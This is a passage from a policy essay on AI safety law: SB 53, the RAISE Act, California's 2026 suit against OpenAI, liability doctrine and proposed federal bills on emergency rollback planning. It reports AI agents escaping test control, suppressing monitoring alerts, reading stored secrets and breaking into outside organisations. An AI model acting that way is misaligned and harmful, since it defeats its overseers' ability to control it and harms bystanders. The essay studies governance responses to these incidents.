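This gives companies a reason to make their promises less specific. Suppose a company promises a live rollback every year and has a 20 per cent chance of missing it in a busy year. If the Attorney General could prove the failure half the time, the expected penalty for a busy year is at most $100,000 (0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million). If the company instead promises rollbacks "where appropriate", it can hold the same drills and expect to pay almost nothing. The sum is trivial for a large developer, but the lawyer who edits the framework has no reason to accept the risk just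 to make a sentence clearer.

A company can also change its promise. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and a justification, but doesn't require the justification to be good or the notice to come before the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law's requirement was "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

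An earlier version of the bill left less room for vagueness. CalMatters' record of the amendments shows that developers would have had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The enacted law requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic. Legislators also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030 and, according to the Assembly's analysis, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. These changes came after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the law's predecessor. Legislators may reasonably have concluded that they had to choose between a weak law and no law.

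New York could still close part of the gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. If the department, which already supervises banks and insurers, used that power to specify what a company must include when it describes its incident response, the company could no longer protect itself by being vague.

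### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He had subpoenaed the company during his investigation, as his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

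Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without their usual protections, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He says the company broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it ran these tests under strict control. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material.

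No court has ruled on any of this. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned only when Hugging Face told it. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, its staff found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July and contacted the company themselves. Sworn evidence could settle this better than any voluntary review has.

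The claim about misleading assurances matters most for contingency planning. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices generally, so a company that tells the public it has robust monitoring can be liable if it doesn't, even if no AI law required the monitoring. Breaking a voluntary commitment can therefore lead to a penalty years after the company made it. The state can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and 400 violations would match the largest single fine under SB 53, so much would depend on how a judge counted them. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and to change them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he said at a press conference, "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

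Boone notes that in the suit, Bonta drew on OpenAI's own reports, including one in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that reporting problems openly will get them into trouble. That risk doesn't justify ignoring what the reports contain, but it is a good argument for making incident reports compulsory, because a company that must report cannot avoid trouble by staying quiet.

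In November, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, under the same statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The older law allows private suits, but only narrowly, because plaintiffs must normally show that they lost money or property to the practice they complain about.

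### What ordinary liability adds

Most other suits against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT tells its users. Florida sued in June, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims, including two for negligence and two for product liability. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, developers could owe damages for defects, much as carmakers do.

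In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what the industry accepts as good practice is evidence of what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. By that reasoning, a developer without a working rollback could not defend itself by showing that its rivals had none either. The 2023 survey, in which 96 per cent of experts endorsed an emergency plan, would help a plaintiff argue that reasonable care includes having one.

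Hand later expressed the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a yearly live drill costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million loss by two percentage points. The drill avoids $2 million in expected losses, so a company that skips it is negligent.

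Liability could in principle enforce contingency planning without any AI statute, and it would adapt as practices improved, but in practice it has large gaps. Victims must know what happened, and the first organisations Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins had not noticed them. Victims must also prove that a better plan would have prevented the loss. And a company can't pay more than it has. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November that the insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

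To see why the last gap matters, suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worth the cost to society but not to the company. Liability therefore works best for mid-sized failures and worst for the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address.

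### The stronger demands before Congress

Federal lawmakers have been debating how much more to require. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports and impose more duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

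The proposals then became stricter. On 19 November three House members from both parties published an outline of what they called sweeping AI safety legislation. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three leading proposals: Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place, and none has passed.

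The table sets out their main demands, with a judgement of what each could do for an emergency plan.

| Demand | Where it appears | Possible use in an emergency | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | An official could refuse a model that has no tested rollback | Failures during internal tests, before anyone applies for approval |
| Government evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI Act | Someone independent could see an alert like OpenAI's of 27 June | Little, if the evaluators see enough and can raise the alarm |
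| Power to block a model | All three | A backstop if a company refuses to withdraw a dangerous model | Stolen copies and published weights |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI Act | More time to prepare | Companies that don't use the time |

Evaluators inside the company would help contingency planning most, because they could observe how it notices failures and decides to stop, the steps that went wrong in 2026. Requiring approval before release is a better-known proposal, but it would have done little about the break-ins. Limits on capability growth address a different worry, that models will become too powerful for any plan to contain. If that happens, good drills won't be enough, so people who expect it have no reason to settle for them.

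The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could reduce how much victims have to argue about whether a developer took reasonable care. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the contents of an emergency plan would be decided largely as they are under SB 53, unless the bill's regulator found another way to influence them.

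Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Requiring a court's agreement protects companies from arbitrary officials, which Anthropic has reason to want after the sudden order against its Fable and Mythos models in June. But in July OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in under three hours. Even a fast court would take longer than that, so under this bill the first response would depend entirely on the company's own plan.

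### Reasons to keep the practice voluntary

The most respectable argument against binding rules is that nobody knows enough to write them. Researchers still can't reliably say which test results mean that a model is dangerous. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Officials who don't know what to specify will write rules that are too vague to help or that specify the wrong thing.

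This is a strong argument against writing capability thresholds into law. It is a much weaker argument against requiring drills, because testing whether staff can replace a model within 12 hours doesn't require new science. The argument regains force when it comes to triggers, since a company can rehearse a withdrawal perfectly and still not know when to order one. But a law could leave the choice of triggers to each company and require it to name them, explain them and show an inspector that its instruments would detect them.

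A related objection is that law preserves bad methods. If legislators had copied Anthropic's first framework in 2023, developers might still have to test every three months with a safety margin that nobody could calculate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made emergency planning a licence condition in 1980 but did not adopt smaller planning zones for small reactors until 2023, whereas AI companies replace their models many times a year.

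Defenders of regulation usually answer that a law can specify the result and leave the method open. A requirement to withdraw a hosted model worldwide within a set time would still make sense after several generations of technology, whereas a requirement to run a particular test every three months would not. This is mostly right, but required results can become outdated too. A 12-hour limit looks demanding for a chatbot but far too slow for agents that can take over a machine in an afternoon. Someone would have to revise the limit, which is a reason to let an agency set the details, as New York has done, rather than write them into the statute.

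Another objection is that regulation produces paperwork. Once a regulator demands a document, a company will hire people who are good at producing documents, and the result can be something like BP's 582-page spill plan. Compliance staff may also take time from the engineers who could have fixed the rollback. The objection is sound, but it applies most to laws like SB 53, which require text and no demonstration. Since it hardly applies when an inspector asks to see the model withdrawn, it is, if anything, a reason to prefer the stricter rule.

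Small firms have a better complaint, which is that compliance takes a larger share of their revenue. If it costs $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4 per cent of it, while a start-up with $5 million spends 40 per cent. Large companies may even welcome such a rule because it keeps competitors out. The state laws address this by reserving most duties for companies with large revenues, but a well-funded start-up with no revenue could then train an equally dangerous model and escape those duties. A fairer threshold might combine computing power with the company's spending, since a night shift is probably affordable for any company that can pay to train a frontier model.

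Companies operating in many jurisdictions also object to overlapping rules. In August 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about letting companies satisfy state law through federal and international frameworks (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Overlapping deadlines cause little difficulty, because a company that always meets the shortest one meets them all. Overlap is a larger problem when governments want different evidence about the same model. New York has a partial solution. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's new office can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

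The remaining argument, that rules would let Chinese developers take the lead, is much weaker against a yearly drill than against a long halt. The laws also apply to foreign companies that offer covered models in their jurisdictions, though weights that anyone can already download can't be recalled. The Chinese government evidently expects AI emergencies in China too.

### Reasons to bind companies

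The case for binding rules starts with people who never agreed to take the risk. Hugging Face became part of OpenAI's test without agreeing to it, and the Philadelphia police received a false tip. Bystanders like these can't switch to another developer, as customers can, and because they have no agreement with the company, its promises to customers and investors don't protect them. Safety laws in other industries are ordinarily justified on the same grounds.

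Opponents can reply that liability already protects bystanders, as in Bonta's suit. They have a point, since California didn't need SB 53 to sue. But the suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years. Liability can punish poor preparation afterwards and perhaps deter some of it, but it can't reveal, before anyone is hurt, that a company has no way to stop an entire category of tests.

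The second reason to bind every developer by law is free riding. All developers benefit when the public trusts AI and lawmakers stay patient, including careless companies that don't help earn that trust. A law that binds everyone removes this advantage. It may even suit careful companies, which would no longer have to choose between preparing properly and keeping up with competitors. The best counterargument is that some careful companies act without being required to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they delayed training or releases in 2026. That is to their credit, but both acted after serious failures of their own.

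The recent record best supports the argument that companies retreat from their promises under competition, but that argument calls for a different law from the ones now in force. xAI and Google DeepMind made their promises vaguer during 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, when the law had been in force for almost eight weeks. SB 53 did not prevent this because it holds a company to its current commitments but lets it replace them with weaker ones. To stop such retreats, a law has to set a minimum that companies can't revise.

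A defender of voluntary practice would say that Anthropic's retreat was partly justified, and that a fixed minimum would have locked in a mistake. Reasonable people can disagree about that for the pause, but the argument is harder to defend for the exercises that disappeared from Anthropic's policy without explanation. Nobody has argued that rehearsing for an incident was a mistake, or that competition made it impractical.

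### Binding only what everyone endorses

That suggests a middle course in which the law requires only the practices that nearly everyone already endorses and leaves disputed measures to further debate. A short law would be enough for contingency planning. It would require a large developer to have a written plan that names a commander and states what would trigger it. Once a year, the developer's staff would hold a drill in which they withdrew one released model, from at least a share of its users, and one model in internal use. An inspector could choose the date and read the logs. A company that failed the drill would have to repeat it, and would face a penalty in proportion to its revenue if it refused.

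Such a law would withstand most objections to regulation. It doesn't depend on measuring danger precisely, it costs little, and people could support it whether or not they think governments should license models. It would also test developers' sincerity, since complying would take only a few days of engineering time for a developer that already does what it tells the public. Any developer that fought the law would have to explain which part of its own framework it found too burdensome.

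Supporters of stronger rules have two good reasons to hesitate over a law that requires only what everybody endorses. First, it gives the industry a veto, because a company can keep any measure out of the law by objecting to it. Under that approach, an airbag requirement for American cars might have taken much longer. Second, a modest law can become an excuse to block a better one. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June, which would override state laws for three years, shows that this concern is realistic. Congress can solve the second problem by setting a minimum and letting states exceed it. The only remedy for the first is to act now on the measures that have agreement without ever rejecting others because they lack it.

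The surveys suggest that agreement would shrink once the law had details. Companies that accept a yearly drill may object to an inspector choosing the date, or to including models they haven't announced. But those disputes are about a few clauses and are far easier to settle than whether to slow AI development.

The existing law closest to this middle course is Illinois's, which requires independent compliance audits from January 2028. How much the audits help contingency planning will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will pass a company whose framework never mentions drills.
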